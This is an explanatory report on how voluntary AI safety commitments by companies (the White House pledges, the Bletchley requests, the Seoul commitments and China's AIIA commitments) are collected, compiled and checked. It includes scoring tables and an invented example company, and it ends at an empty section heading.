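# Voluntary AI safety commitments: how company reports are collected, compiled and checked

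## Voluntary safety promises and the bodies that follow them up

Since 2023, many of the largest AI developers have made public promises to governments and industry bodies about how they will keep their systems safe. Among other things, they have promised to test systems before releasing them to the public, protect them from theft and publish what they can and cannot do. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking these promises, so governments, research institutes and international organisations have mostly relied on asking the companies whether they have kept them.

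A voluntary safety promise is called a self-commitment, and a company that has signed one is a signatory. A disclosure is the company's later account, in a questionnaire or a published report, of how it carries out the promise. A collecting body is the ministry, institute, alliance or international organisation that requests disclosures and publishes them.

Many disclosures describe a company's safety organisation, meaning the teams, committees and decision rights through which it manages AI risk, including who can stop a launch. Others describe its safety framework, a published policy on how the company identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its systems. Companies also report on their tests. An evaluation dataset is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a scoring rule, for example 500 requests for help with fraud and a rule for counting refusals. In red teaming, people or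 programs try to make a system behave harmfully, changing their approach as they learn what works.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced promises from seven companies, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a copy of the announcement in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. The companies undertook to:

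1. red-team their models, with their own staff and with outside experts, for misuse, harm to society and dangers to national security such as biological and cyber attacks;
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal staff;
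4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of origin;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
7. give priority to research on bias, discrimination, privacy and other risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

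These promises differ in how easily an outsider could catch a company breaking them. Anyone can see whether a report exists, but almost nobody outside a company can see how well it guards its model weights, and it is hard to say what would count as failing to "prioritize" research. The second promise had a visible result. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among its founders.

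Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024), bringing the total to 16.

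The companies did not all sign the same text. Where the July version mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers a great many later models, but if the frontier moves, a company that launches the second-best model in the world does not have to report on it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the version for the second group, compares each new model with the company's own most advanced one, which makes more sense for a firm that trails the leaders. It also softens the first promise, since these companies attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

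Both versions are fairly specific about public reporting. For every significant new public release within scope, a company promises a report covering the safety evaluations it ran, the performance limits that bear on how people should use the model, the model's effects on risks such as bias, and the results of the adversarial testing it used to judge whether the model was fit for release. The first promise adds a description of the company's red-teaming and safety procedures. One large exception allows a company to leave out findings on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible, and the company itself decides when this exception applies.

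Neither version has a standard form for these reports, an office that receives them or a date by which the first one is due. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that some promises called for outside oversight but did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Ee and O'Brien found that nothing in the text connects the results of red teaming to the decision to release. A company could run the tests, find serious problems, launch anyway and still have kept the first promise as written. But the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

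### The main pledges side by side

Later pledges reused much of this content. The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeat all eight White House promises in a single sentence as "current best practices" and add a promise to publish a safety framework. China's version, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), has six promises, and the first is to set up a safety team with a named leader. The G7 code of conduct differs from these pledges because the governments of seven large industrial democracies addressed it to AI developers in general. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) later built a questionnaire around it.

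The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 include promises to improve understanding of how people use AI and to evaluate systems in many languages, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). They have less to do with severe risk. telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine signatories, including Google, OpenAI and the Indian firm Sarvam.

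| Pledge | Date | Signatories | Collecting body | Report | Deadline | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7, later 16 | None | Public, for each significant new model in scope | None | None |
| G7 code of conduct | October 2023 | No signing list | OECD, through a later questionnaire | Public | None | None |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 at launch | None in the text; Britain and South Korea followed up | Public safety framework | Next summit, in France | None |
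| China's AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | 17 at launch | None in the text; the industry alliance followed up | Disclosure of safety measures, in general terms | None | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure |
| New Delhi commitments | February 2026 | At least 9 | Unclear | On AI use | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | 6 | None; reports go to each company's board | Internal | December 2026 and January 2027, set afterwards | Outside auditor |

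In the American, Seoul and Chinese cases, companies made their promises first, and arrangements for following them up came later, if at all. Of the pledges from 2023 and 2024, only Seoul's set a deadline, the French summit. Because a general promise to be transparent has no due date, the deadline was useful: anyone could check on the day of the summit which companies had published a framework.

The accord in the last row is the newest and, unlike the other promises, includes checks in its own text. President Donald Trump and six companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it sets out four layers of control: technical monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee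 to receive reports from the internal team and the auditor. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so each company may be audited differently.

The companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting on 3 December 2026, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording is weaker for the board committee's first review of compliance, which the companies "will aim" to hold by that January date.

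### Having a policy, reporting it and following it

Having a safety policy, telling others about it, and doing what it requires are separate achievements, though people often treat them as one. A careful team may test thoroughly for years without writing down its practices, and another company may publish an excellent policy that its staff skip when a launch is late.

The Seoul text separates substance, adherence and public reporting more clearly than most. Its first five paragraphs set out what companies are to do: assess risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how safeguards will keep the risk below them, decide in advance what happens if the safeguards fail, and keep improving these practices. The sixth paragraph is a promise to adhere to the first five. The seventh and eighth cover what companies tell the public about how the work is going and what part,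 if any, outsiders play in judging it.

Even so, the opening lines blur the distinction. The signatories undertake "to demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". A framework sets out what a company intends to do about a dangerous model. Publishing it proves that the company has a policy and has reported it, but not that the company followed the policy, since the events that would test it may not have happened yet. The sixth paragraph has a similar weakness. Companies are to adhere by creating governance frameworks and assigning roles and resources, and a company can show most of that on paper too.

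### One promise through five steps

A voluntary commitment can go through five steps: a company makes a promise, the company reports on it, a collecting body compiles reports from many companies, other companies use one company's practice as a model, and someone outside the company carries out a check. Few promises go through all five, and the check can come at any point after the promise. The example below follows one promise, to red-team before release, through all five steps. Larkfield AI and all the figures about it and its competitors are invented.

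Larkfield, a hypothetical company, signs a pledge to red-team every new model before release. The public can now hold the company to that pledge, but it is evidence of an intention at most. It doesn't specify how long the testing will last, who will do it or what result would stop a launch. Real pledges are not much more specific. In the White House announcement of September 2023, companies commit to testing systems "before their release", but the numbered promise itself requires red teaming "for all major public releases" without specifying when. The AGORA copy of China's commitments is firmer on timing, with testing before each release or update.

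In March, Larkfield's staff and four outside specialists spend two weeks attacking a new model. They find 60 ways to get harmful answers out of it, and engineers block 45 of them. The company then trains the model for another month, repeats a handful of the attacks on the new version and releases it in May. Ee and O'Brien raised this possibility in 2023, when they asked whether outside experts would test the version about to be released or an earlier one that might still change.

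**Report.** Larkfield's disclosure reads: "Internal and external experts red-teamed the model before release, and we addressed the issues they identified." This is the first evidence that any testing took place, and it carries some weight because a lie could be exposed and embarrass the company. But the word "addressed" leaves out the 15 open problems and the extra month of training. Larkfield may have had a good reason to omit details, since describing attacks that still work would help attackers. The Seoul text also allows companies to withhold sensitive commercial information in some cases. Readers of the disclosure cannot tell whether an omission protects the public or Larkfield.

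A collecting body asks 20 companies the same questions and publishes a table in which 18 report that they red-team before release. Readers can now compare the companies, and the two blank cells may be the most useful part of the table because they put pressure on two identifiable companies. But the table hides the differences among the other 18. A competitor that tested for four months gets the same tick as Larkfield, which tested for two weeks. The claim also tends to get stronger as people repeat it, so that "18 companies report that they red-team" becomes "18 companies red-team" without any new evidence.

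The collecting body likes Larkfield's clear description and prints it in a guide to good practice. A smaller company copies the procedure, including the two weeks, the mixed team and the outside specialists. The procedure's spread is evidence that other companies find it clear and affordable, but not that it catches dangerous behaviour, and the company that copied it has never heard of the 15 open problems. The copying is still useful because once several companies claim to follow the same written procedure, an assessor can hold them to a definite standard, which the original promise did not supply.

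How much a check reveals depends on what the checker can see. Suppose an assessor scores companies from their public documents, as researchers have done with the White House promises. Larkfield would get full marks for red teaming because its documents mention it. This method does identify companies that published nothing, so it is a decent test of reporting.

An auditor with access to Larkfield's internal records could compare the version that the specialists attacked in March with the one that went on sale in May. She could also find the 15 open problems and the name of the manager who approved the launch. The body that compiled the table of 20 companies could not have included these details, because Larkfield had left them out of its own report. The auditor would still struggle to say whether two weeks of attacks was enough, since the White House text describes safety evaluation as "an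 open area of scientific inquiry". If she reports only to a committee of Larkfield's board, as the accord of 2026 provides, the public will not see her findings, only Larkfield's statement that it "addressed" issues.

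## How Britain and South Korea gathered company safety policies

The White House commitments of July 2023 put nobody in charge of receiving the companies' reports. The British government took on part of that job in September, when its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The companies published their answers on 27 October, five days before the summit opened, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

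### The request before Bletchley

The government asked about nine areas of safety:

1. responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what dangers to look for as models grow stronger and when to slow down or stop;
2. evaluations and red teaming;
3. reporting on models and sharing information with governments, other developers and users;
4. security, including the protection of model weights;
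5. a channel through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities;
6. ways to identify AI-generated material;
7. research on the risks of AI;
8. preventing and monitoring misuse;
9. controls on training data, and audits of it.

Many of the companies had already made promises on six of these at the White House. Britain added capability scaling, misuse and training data.

The press release names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as companies that answered, and the UK government's page of links to the answers also includes Inflection. These seven companies were the first to sign the White House commitments, so Britain got more detail from companies that had already volunteered. The government described the recipients only as "several leading AI companies", so it is unclear whether any others ignored the request.

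The UK government published a companion paper the same day, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), with detailed practices under the same nine headings. The most ambitious practices concern capability scaling. For example, a company might want to avoid releasing a model that makes cyberattacks much easier. Before building the model, the company would set a threshold, defined by test results that signal this danger. The definition would be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether the model had reached the threshold. The company would also choose the extra safeguards needed at that threshold, and prepare to halt training or release if they weren't ready. Once the safeguards were in place, it would assess how much risk remained. Because tests can miss things, the government suggested setting thresholds low, so that a model that overshoots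 one isn't immediately dangerous.

Under the same heading, a company would tell the relevant public authority when a model met a threshold, and again before release, after adding the safeguards and reassessing the risk. If companies had done this routinely, the government would have received regular updates, which are much more useful than a set of documents from one week in October. But all of this was optional, as the government called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and let them judge which practices applied to them. Its press release also acknowledged that nobody had yet established best practice for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

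The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, thought most of the requests were reasonable, but its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) called some omissions glaring, including independent risk assessments. The companion paper includes outside evaluators and independent audits only as practices within broader headings, so a company could write something under all nine headings without allowing any outside review.

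### How researchers graded the answers

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published a quick assessment of the six companies in the press release. The assessment, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, divides the companion paper into 42 practices. Fifteen researchers compared each company's answers with these practices. They gave two points if an answer met the practice, one if it maybe did and none if it failed, for a maximum score of 84. At least two people assigned and checked every mark.

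| Company | Score | Grade | Where it lost most marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Training-data controls |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling: policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Capability scaling: pointed to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling: policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Model reporting and information sharing |
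| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights; misuse |

The reviewers' main finding was that no company met more than 82% of best practices. Because the scoring gave half marks, the true figure could be a good deal lower. A company could score 82% by clearly meeting 27 of the 42 practices and getting a "maybe" on the other 15. The scheme also gives every practice the same weight, so a company earns as much for conducting safety research as for preparing to pause a dangerous project. The government had offered the practices as options to choose from, but the reviewers scored companies on all of them.

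Anthropic lost most of its marks on training data, apparently because it misread the question. It wrote about its users' data when the government meant training datasets in general, so its low mark is weak evidence about how it handled those datasets. Meta's result partly reflects a real dispute about openness. A developer that publishes its model weights cannot guard them afterwards and has much less control over how people use them.

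I would trust the ranking less than two patterns that hold across all six companies.

All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, though the reviewers suspected that its wording was too loose. None met either the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data or that of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case of misuse. These results would hold even if a few marks were disputed.

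### What a request for policies can obtain

A request like Britain's takes very little effort compared with an audit. The companies had about a month to respond after a minister asked, and several of the world's largest AI developers published their practices on the same day under the same headings. The common headings made gaps easy to spot. Without them, Amazon could have written mainly about the physical security of its data centres, which the reviewers praised, and left out information sharing with governments. Because the documents are dated, anyone can also compare them with what the companies say or do a year later.

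It is harder to tell how much the request changed companies' practices. Anthropic had already published its scaling policy, and other companies may only have gathered existing material. A deadline can lead a company to write down its existing practices without adopting new ones.

Policy documents also omit most of what an inspector would want to know, such as the results of failed tests or how many staff can copy a model's weights. A government that asks for these details in confidence may get fuller answers, but outsiders cannot check them. A single round of questions also leaves misunderstandings uncorrected. One follow-up message to Anthropic might have settled which data the government meant.

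### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. The commitments are grouped under three outcomes: effective risk management, accountability, and openness to outsiders, including governments. Companies that already had a framework did not need to write another, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

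Britain had listed risk thresholds as one option for companies, and in Seoul companies promised to set them. The strongest line in AGORA's copy of the text commits companies, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government and others "as appropriate", and judges how much risk remains.

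The Seoul promise lets companies change their approach over time, including by rewriting their frameworks, if they publicly explain the changes, give reasons and still meet the three outcomes. This clause has become more important since Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest developers had weakened key commitments.

The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models, so a company behind the leaders could argue, as it could under the first White House text, that it has little to report. But the promise to publish a framework has no written exception for such companies.

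MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025 that Britain had added Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories, bringing the total to 20. Frameworks were due by the Paris summit the following week, so a new signatory without one had only days to produce it.

### Who published a framework

The most useful public record is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The table below compares the index in early 2025, around the deadline, with the index in December 2025.

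| Record | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework in the index by early 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft in early 2025, full version later | xAI |
| Nothing in early 2025, framework by December | Nvidia |
| A narrower document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

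By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework: ten of the original 16 and two of the four that joined later. Not every framework resulted from the Seoul promise, since Anthropic's policy predates the summit. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones, but METR left both companies off its main list in both the earlier and later versions. Including them would bring the count to 14.

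Sources disagree on whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. In a questionnaire included in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and grades developers, asked signatories to choose the description that best fitted their framework, from "not published" through "implementation in progress" to "substantially implemented". In a table from November 2025, the institute recorded Zhipu, under its newer name Z.ai, as having published a framework and begun to implement it. A month later, METR still listed it among the companies without one. The table's wording matches an answer option in the questionnaire, so Zhipu may well have supplied the answer. METR's entry is safer to rely on because there is no document to read.

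According to the same table, Anthropic and xAI had substantially implemented their frameworks, while OpenAI was still implementing its own. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had gone. Asking companies directly can produce this information, which an index of published documents would not include. But the answers rely on the company's word, and "substantially" is vague enough that a company could overstate its progress.

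The Midas Project (2025), another outside group that tracks the promises of AI companies, applied a tougher test than publication. In February 2025 it found that most of the 16 original signatories had not met every part of the promise, and it named Meta, Mistral and xAI. This is consistent with METR's count, because a company can publish on time but leave out much of what it promised to explain. METR records that a document exists and says that a listing is not an endorsement.

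*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found many of the commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether a company has kept them. Several companies have revised their frameworks since METR's December count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller versions, although these sometimes lack independent audits or clear decision authority.

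### The missing official account

Neither host government appears to have published its own account of which companies kept their Seoul commitments. The update log on the UK government's page for the commitments has two entries, one for first publication and one for the additional signatories of February 2025. The simplest account would have been a table of 20 names, each with a link to a safety policy or a blank, and METR produced nearly that without any official powers.

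The British and South Korean governments may know more than they have published. The Seoul text provides for companies to share details that are too sensitive for the public with "trusted actors", including their home governments, which it defines by the location of a company's headquarters. This arrangement suits the US government much better than the British one. No signatory has its headquarters in Britain (Google DeepMind is in London, but its American parent signed), and only Naver and Samsung have theirs in South Korea. The two governments that announced the promises therefore had a weak claim to the confidential evidence, though they could still have reported on the public evidence.

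### How South Korea studied its companies

South Korea had a second set of promises to follow, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which 14 Korean and foreign companies made at the same summit. Yoo, Noh and colleagues (2024) summarised it in *Global AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Software Policy and Research Institute, a Korean public research body. The companies promised to consider feedback from AI safety institutes, keep investing in advanced AI, help small firms grow and build AI that serves vulnerable people. A company could do much of this without telling anyone how it handles severe risks.

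The Korean government also announced at the summit that it would set up its own AI Safety Institute. Yoo and colleagues expected the institute to develop safety tests, do research, work on standards and cooperate with industry and foreign institutes. The main tasks they foresaw did not include collecting regular reports from companies.

The nearest Korean counterpart to Britain's exercise came from the same research institute in October 2024. In *Corporate Efforts for Responsible AI and Implications*, Jang, Noh and colleagues (2024) examined whether large companies had dedicated safety teams, what powers those teams held, and whether the companies had principles or frameworks for AI risk. They worked from public documents, whereas in Britain companies had written answers to the government's questions. Their main sources for Korean firms were business reports and environmental, social and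 governance (ESG) reports.

Jang and colleagues picked foreign companies that had already made their safety teams and frameworks public, and Korean companies that had recently described their work on responsible AI. Since almost every company in the study therefore had some safety work to describe, the study is a good guide to the forms that safety organisations take, but we can't tell from it how common such organisations are.

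| Korean company | Safety organisation in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Naver | Future AI Center, which reports directly to the chief executive and oversees safety policy |
| LG AI Research | Ethics committee and ethics office, with a working group for the companies of the LG group |
| Kakao | Technology ethics committee, where the technology chiefs of its affiliates meet monthly |
| KT | Responsible AI Center, founded in April 2024 |
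| SK Telecom | AI governance unit under the executive in charge of external relations |

Committees that span a whole business group are characteristic of Korean companies. Kakao's includes its bank and its payments company, which face different risks from the same technology. Jang and colleagues also found that Korean firms tended to assess risk project by project, according to what each system was for, while foreign developers concentrated on malicious uses such as cyberattacks and weapons. Naver was closer to the foreign developers in one respect, because it had drafted a safety framework in June 2024.

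LG gave the most concrete example, a project to make customer service more efficient. LG staff checked the training data for sensitive personal information and hateful language, then ranked the problems by danger and difficulty. They decided that researchers should remove abusive language and build an automatic filter, and they documented the risks found and the improvements made. This example is more informative than a statement that LG has an ethics process, but LG chose it and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the result.

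Jang and colleagues concluded that the heads of dedicated safety teams mostly had senior executive rank and the power to stop or change work on a high-risk model. If that is right, it is the study's most important finding, because a safety team without that power can only advise. But they give no example of anyone using that power. They also cite earlier research that found weak authority and frequent reorganisation were among the main obstacles to ethics work inside companies.

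Reorganisations are also a problem for this kind of study. OpenAI dissolved its team for the safety of future superintelligent systems in May 2024, five months before the study came out. Meta had broken up its responsible AI team in November 2023 and left the work to product developers. Both changes were public, so the researchers could include them. If a company quietly halved such a team or stopped consulting it, its annual report would probably look the same.

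Jang and colleagues also drew on a survey by the consultancy Accenture and Stanford University, carried out in February and March 2024. It covered more than 1,000 organisations in 22 countries, all with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of these, 51% said they considered privacy and data-governance risks in their AI strategy, but only 29% said they considered risks to fairness. The companies assessed themselves, and many of them use AI without developing advanced models. The published results are totals, so they show where businesses in general feel weak but cannot be used to hold Naver or Kakao accountable.

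The case studies don't include Samsung, even though it is one of South Korea's largest companies and one of only two Korean signatories to the Seoul commitments. Samsung's document in METR's index is also narrow, so there is little public information about its safety policies.

There is no public sign that the AI Safety Institute or the science ministry has since asked Naver, LG, Samsung or Kakao for regular reports on their safety teams, though either could have done so privately. Jang and colleagues had recommended continued fact-finding on whether Korean companies were setting up internal safety systems and putting them into practice. Annual reports may be enough to show whether a company has set up such a system, but someone would have to ask the company for records not written for investors to find out whether it uses the system.

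## How China collected disclosures from its AI companies

In China, a state research institute asked companies directly about their safety work, whereas Jang and colleagues studied South Korea's safety teams by reading documents that companies had produced for investors. The institute had drafted a set of safety promises, which 17 companies signed in December 2024. It gave them until mid-March 2025 to explain how they were carrying out the promises, and in July 2025 it published a summary of their answers on a website. Britain and South Korea never publicly organised a follow-up like this for the Seoul commitments. But the Chinese website has much less information about individual companies than the answers that Britain published in 2023.

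### CAICT and the industry alliance

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It advises on policy, helps to write technical standards and tests AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which issued the commitments, is formally an industry body, but CAICT runs its secretariat, and Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, according to Anquan Neican (2025), a Chinese security news site that reposted a CAICT statement. The text of the commitments describes them as industry self-regulation, but CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026) says that CAICT researched and drafted them and released them through the alliance.

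Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the ministry's backing gives the promises extra weight because industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities. An earlier pledge has already contributed to law. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the alliance, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations and wrote a self-discipline pledge. Chinese regulators later built on this work in their rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

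This history gives companies a reason to answer CAICT even though nobody can fine them for ignoring it. It may also make them careful about what they write, since a practice they describe this year could become a requirement later. CAICT also has an interest in the outcome, because it drafted the promises, collects the disclosures and writes the guidance, and an unflattering compilation would reflect badly on its own project.

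### Six promises and their counterparts in Seoul

The alliance launched the AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the start-up DeepSeek, as well as two companies from state-owned groups, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

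The table below sets the six promises, from AGORA's English copy, beside the nearest parts of the Seoul text.

| Promise | China, December 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | A safety team with a named leader; "realistic" risk baselines; safeguards for open-source releases; procedures for finding and handling risks | Thresholds for intolerable risk, and no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep the risk below them |
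| 2. Model testing | Red teaming before each release or update; tests of reasoning, and of reliability in fields such as medicine and law | Red teaming by staff and outsiders for severe and novel threats |
| 3. Data security | Defences against deliberately corrupted training data; encryption and access controls for business data and users' files | No separate promise |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Monitoring of software and hardware; regular simulated break-ins; an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities | Protection of unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff |
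| 5. Transparency | Information on safety practices and on each model's functions, limits and risks | Similar information on models, plus a published safety framework and further detail for governments |
| 6. Frontier safety research | Research on bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; publication of findings | Research on risks to society |

The Chinese commitments differ most from the Seoul ones in risk management. They use risk baselines instead of thresholds that can stop a project, with no explanation of what happens when a model falls short of a baseline. The word "realistic" adds little clarity, because the Chinese phrase is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs" and each company decides what its needs are.

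Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives real help to someone attacking a power grid. Under the Seoul text, the developer should already have decided whether this is intolerable and, if so, must hold the model back until the safeguards work. Under the Chinese text, it should have a baseline and a procedure for dealing with the problem, but it could release the model with a warning and argue that it had kept its promise.

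Singer suggests this difference arose because the Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy and was still worried about the effects of its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. Fixed red lines might have looked like another round of restrictions.

Singer reads the testing commitments in both pledges as promises to red-team for severe threats. This seems too generous to the Chinese text, which requires red teaming but prioritizes general abilities and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could follow this wording closely by checking whether its model gives sound legal advice, without ever checking whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

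China's commitments are more demanding than Seoul's in other respects. They are more detailed on data and infrastructure, and they cover open-source releases, which matters because DeepSeek and several other signatories publish their model weights. They require "appropriate" safety measures for such releases but give no examples. They also apply to AI models in general, so a company cannot excuse itself on the grounds that it trails the leaders, as it might under the Seoul text.

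The transparency promise would be harder for outsiders to check than Seoul's because it doesn't require a specific document. A company could keep its promise to "proactively disclose" its safety measures by publishing a long report or a few paragraphs on its website.

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, have signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) concluded that none had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, which fits the gaps in METR's index. An account of how they carry out the Chinese commitments would therefore be especially useful.

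### From a request to a public website

CAICT asked signatories to send details of their work by 15 March 2025, less than three months after the launch. Concordia AI reported that the request included the structure of safety teams and the companies' safety evaluation datasets, and that CAICT planned to compile good practices for the industry. CAICT also encouraged the companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, with two American safety frameworks as reference points.

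Of the two named items, a description of a safety team shows who is responsible, and perhaps whether that person can delay a launch. An evaluation dataset shows what the company looks for. To run the same test on another company's model, or to notice that the test left out a whole category of harm, CAICT would need the actual prompts and the scoring rule, not just a description such as "5,000 questions on content safety".

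Publishing the prompts could let developers train their models to pass the test, and some prompts might give attackers ideas. CAICT could avoid both problems by keeping the prompts private and publishing their number, the subjects and languages they cover, and how companies score the answers.

The public result was a website for the commitments, which CAICT and the alliance opened in July 2025 during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes it as a list of signatories with brief summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six promises. The site showed five new signatories, bringing the total to 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE.

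CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed their practices. It lists some of the subjects they covered:

- the structure of safety teams;
- plans for managing risk;
- safety risk baselines;
- red-teaming methods;
- emergency response.

The five subjects on this list, which CAICT chose to illustrate what companies had disclosed, do not include evaluation datasets. CAICT had asked about datasets in March, and they would have been the most useful subject for comparing the companies' tests. The list is not exhaustive, so some companies may have described their datasets. They may also have sent the information to CAICT, which kept it private.

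Eighteen of the 22 companies responded, a high rate for a voluntary exercise. CAICT does not name them in its report. Only 17 companies signed in December 2024, so if all 18 were signatories, at least one had joined later. If all five later signatories responded, then 13 of the original 17 did and four did not. Any of the four companies that did not respond may have had an innocent reason, especially if it joined shortly before July.

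In Britain's 2023 exercise, each company produced a separate document, so the Cambridge reviewers could score each one. China's website is easier to read because it puts short summaries under six headings. But Concordia AI found the disclosures relatively generic, with little detail about individual companies' practices. They might be enough for a smaller company looking for ideas, but they would be much less useful to a customer who wants to know whether Baidu red-teams every update.

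### How much the 43 practices cover

The totals allow a rough calculation of how complete the disclosures could be. Imagine a grid with a row for each of the 18 companies and a column for each of the six promises. It has 108 cells, and a cell counts as filled if the company has disclosed anything about that promise. If each of the 43 practices describes one company's work on one promise, the practices fill at most 43 cells:

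43 ÷ (18 × 6) = 43 ÷ 108 ≈ 40%

This would be an average of 2.4 practices per company across six promises. The true share of filled cells could be lower, because a company might describe two practices under the same promise, such as a red-teaming method and a test for false statements. Each of the 18 companies disclosed something, so at least 18 of the 108 cells are filled, or about 17%. Adding rows for the four signatories that disclosed nothing would make 132 cells and lower the maximum to 33%.

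All of these maximums hold only if each practice belongs to one company and one promise, and there is good reason to doubt that. Concordia AI calls the 43 items "common practices". CAICT's phrase is closer to "typical practices of the disclosing companies", which could mean examples from particular companies or summaries of what several of them do. If one item described a safety committee that reports to senior management, and seven companies had such a committee, that item would fill seven cells.

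If the items were shared in this way, 43 of them could fill the whole grid, with each covering about 2.5 cells on average (108 ÷ 43) and no overlap. The totals are therefore compatible with anything from 17% to complete coverage, so they don't show that Chinese companies reported on 40% of the promises.

Concordia AI's description makes shared items more likely, but a vague entry could still come from one company. CAICT could resolve the question by putting a company name and a promise number beside each practice. It presumably has this information, since the companies sent their answers separately. These labels would also show which promises companies tended to skip. If 15 companies described their safety teams and only three described how they protect training data, CAICT would know to ask the others about training data.

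### What the framework of July 2025 added

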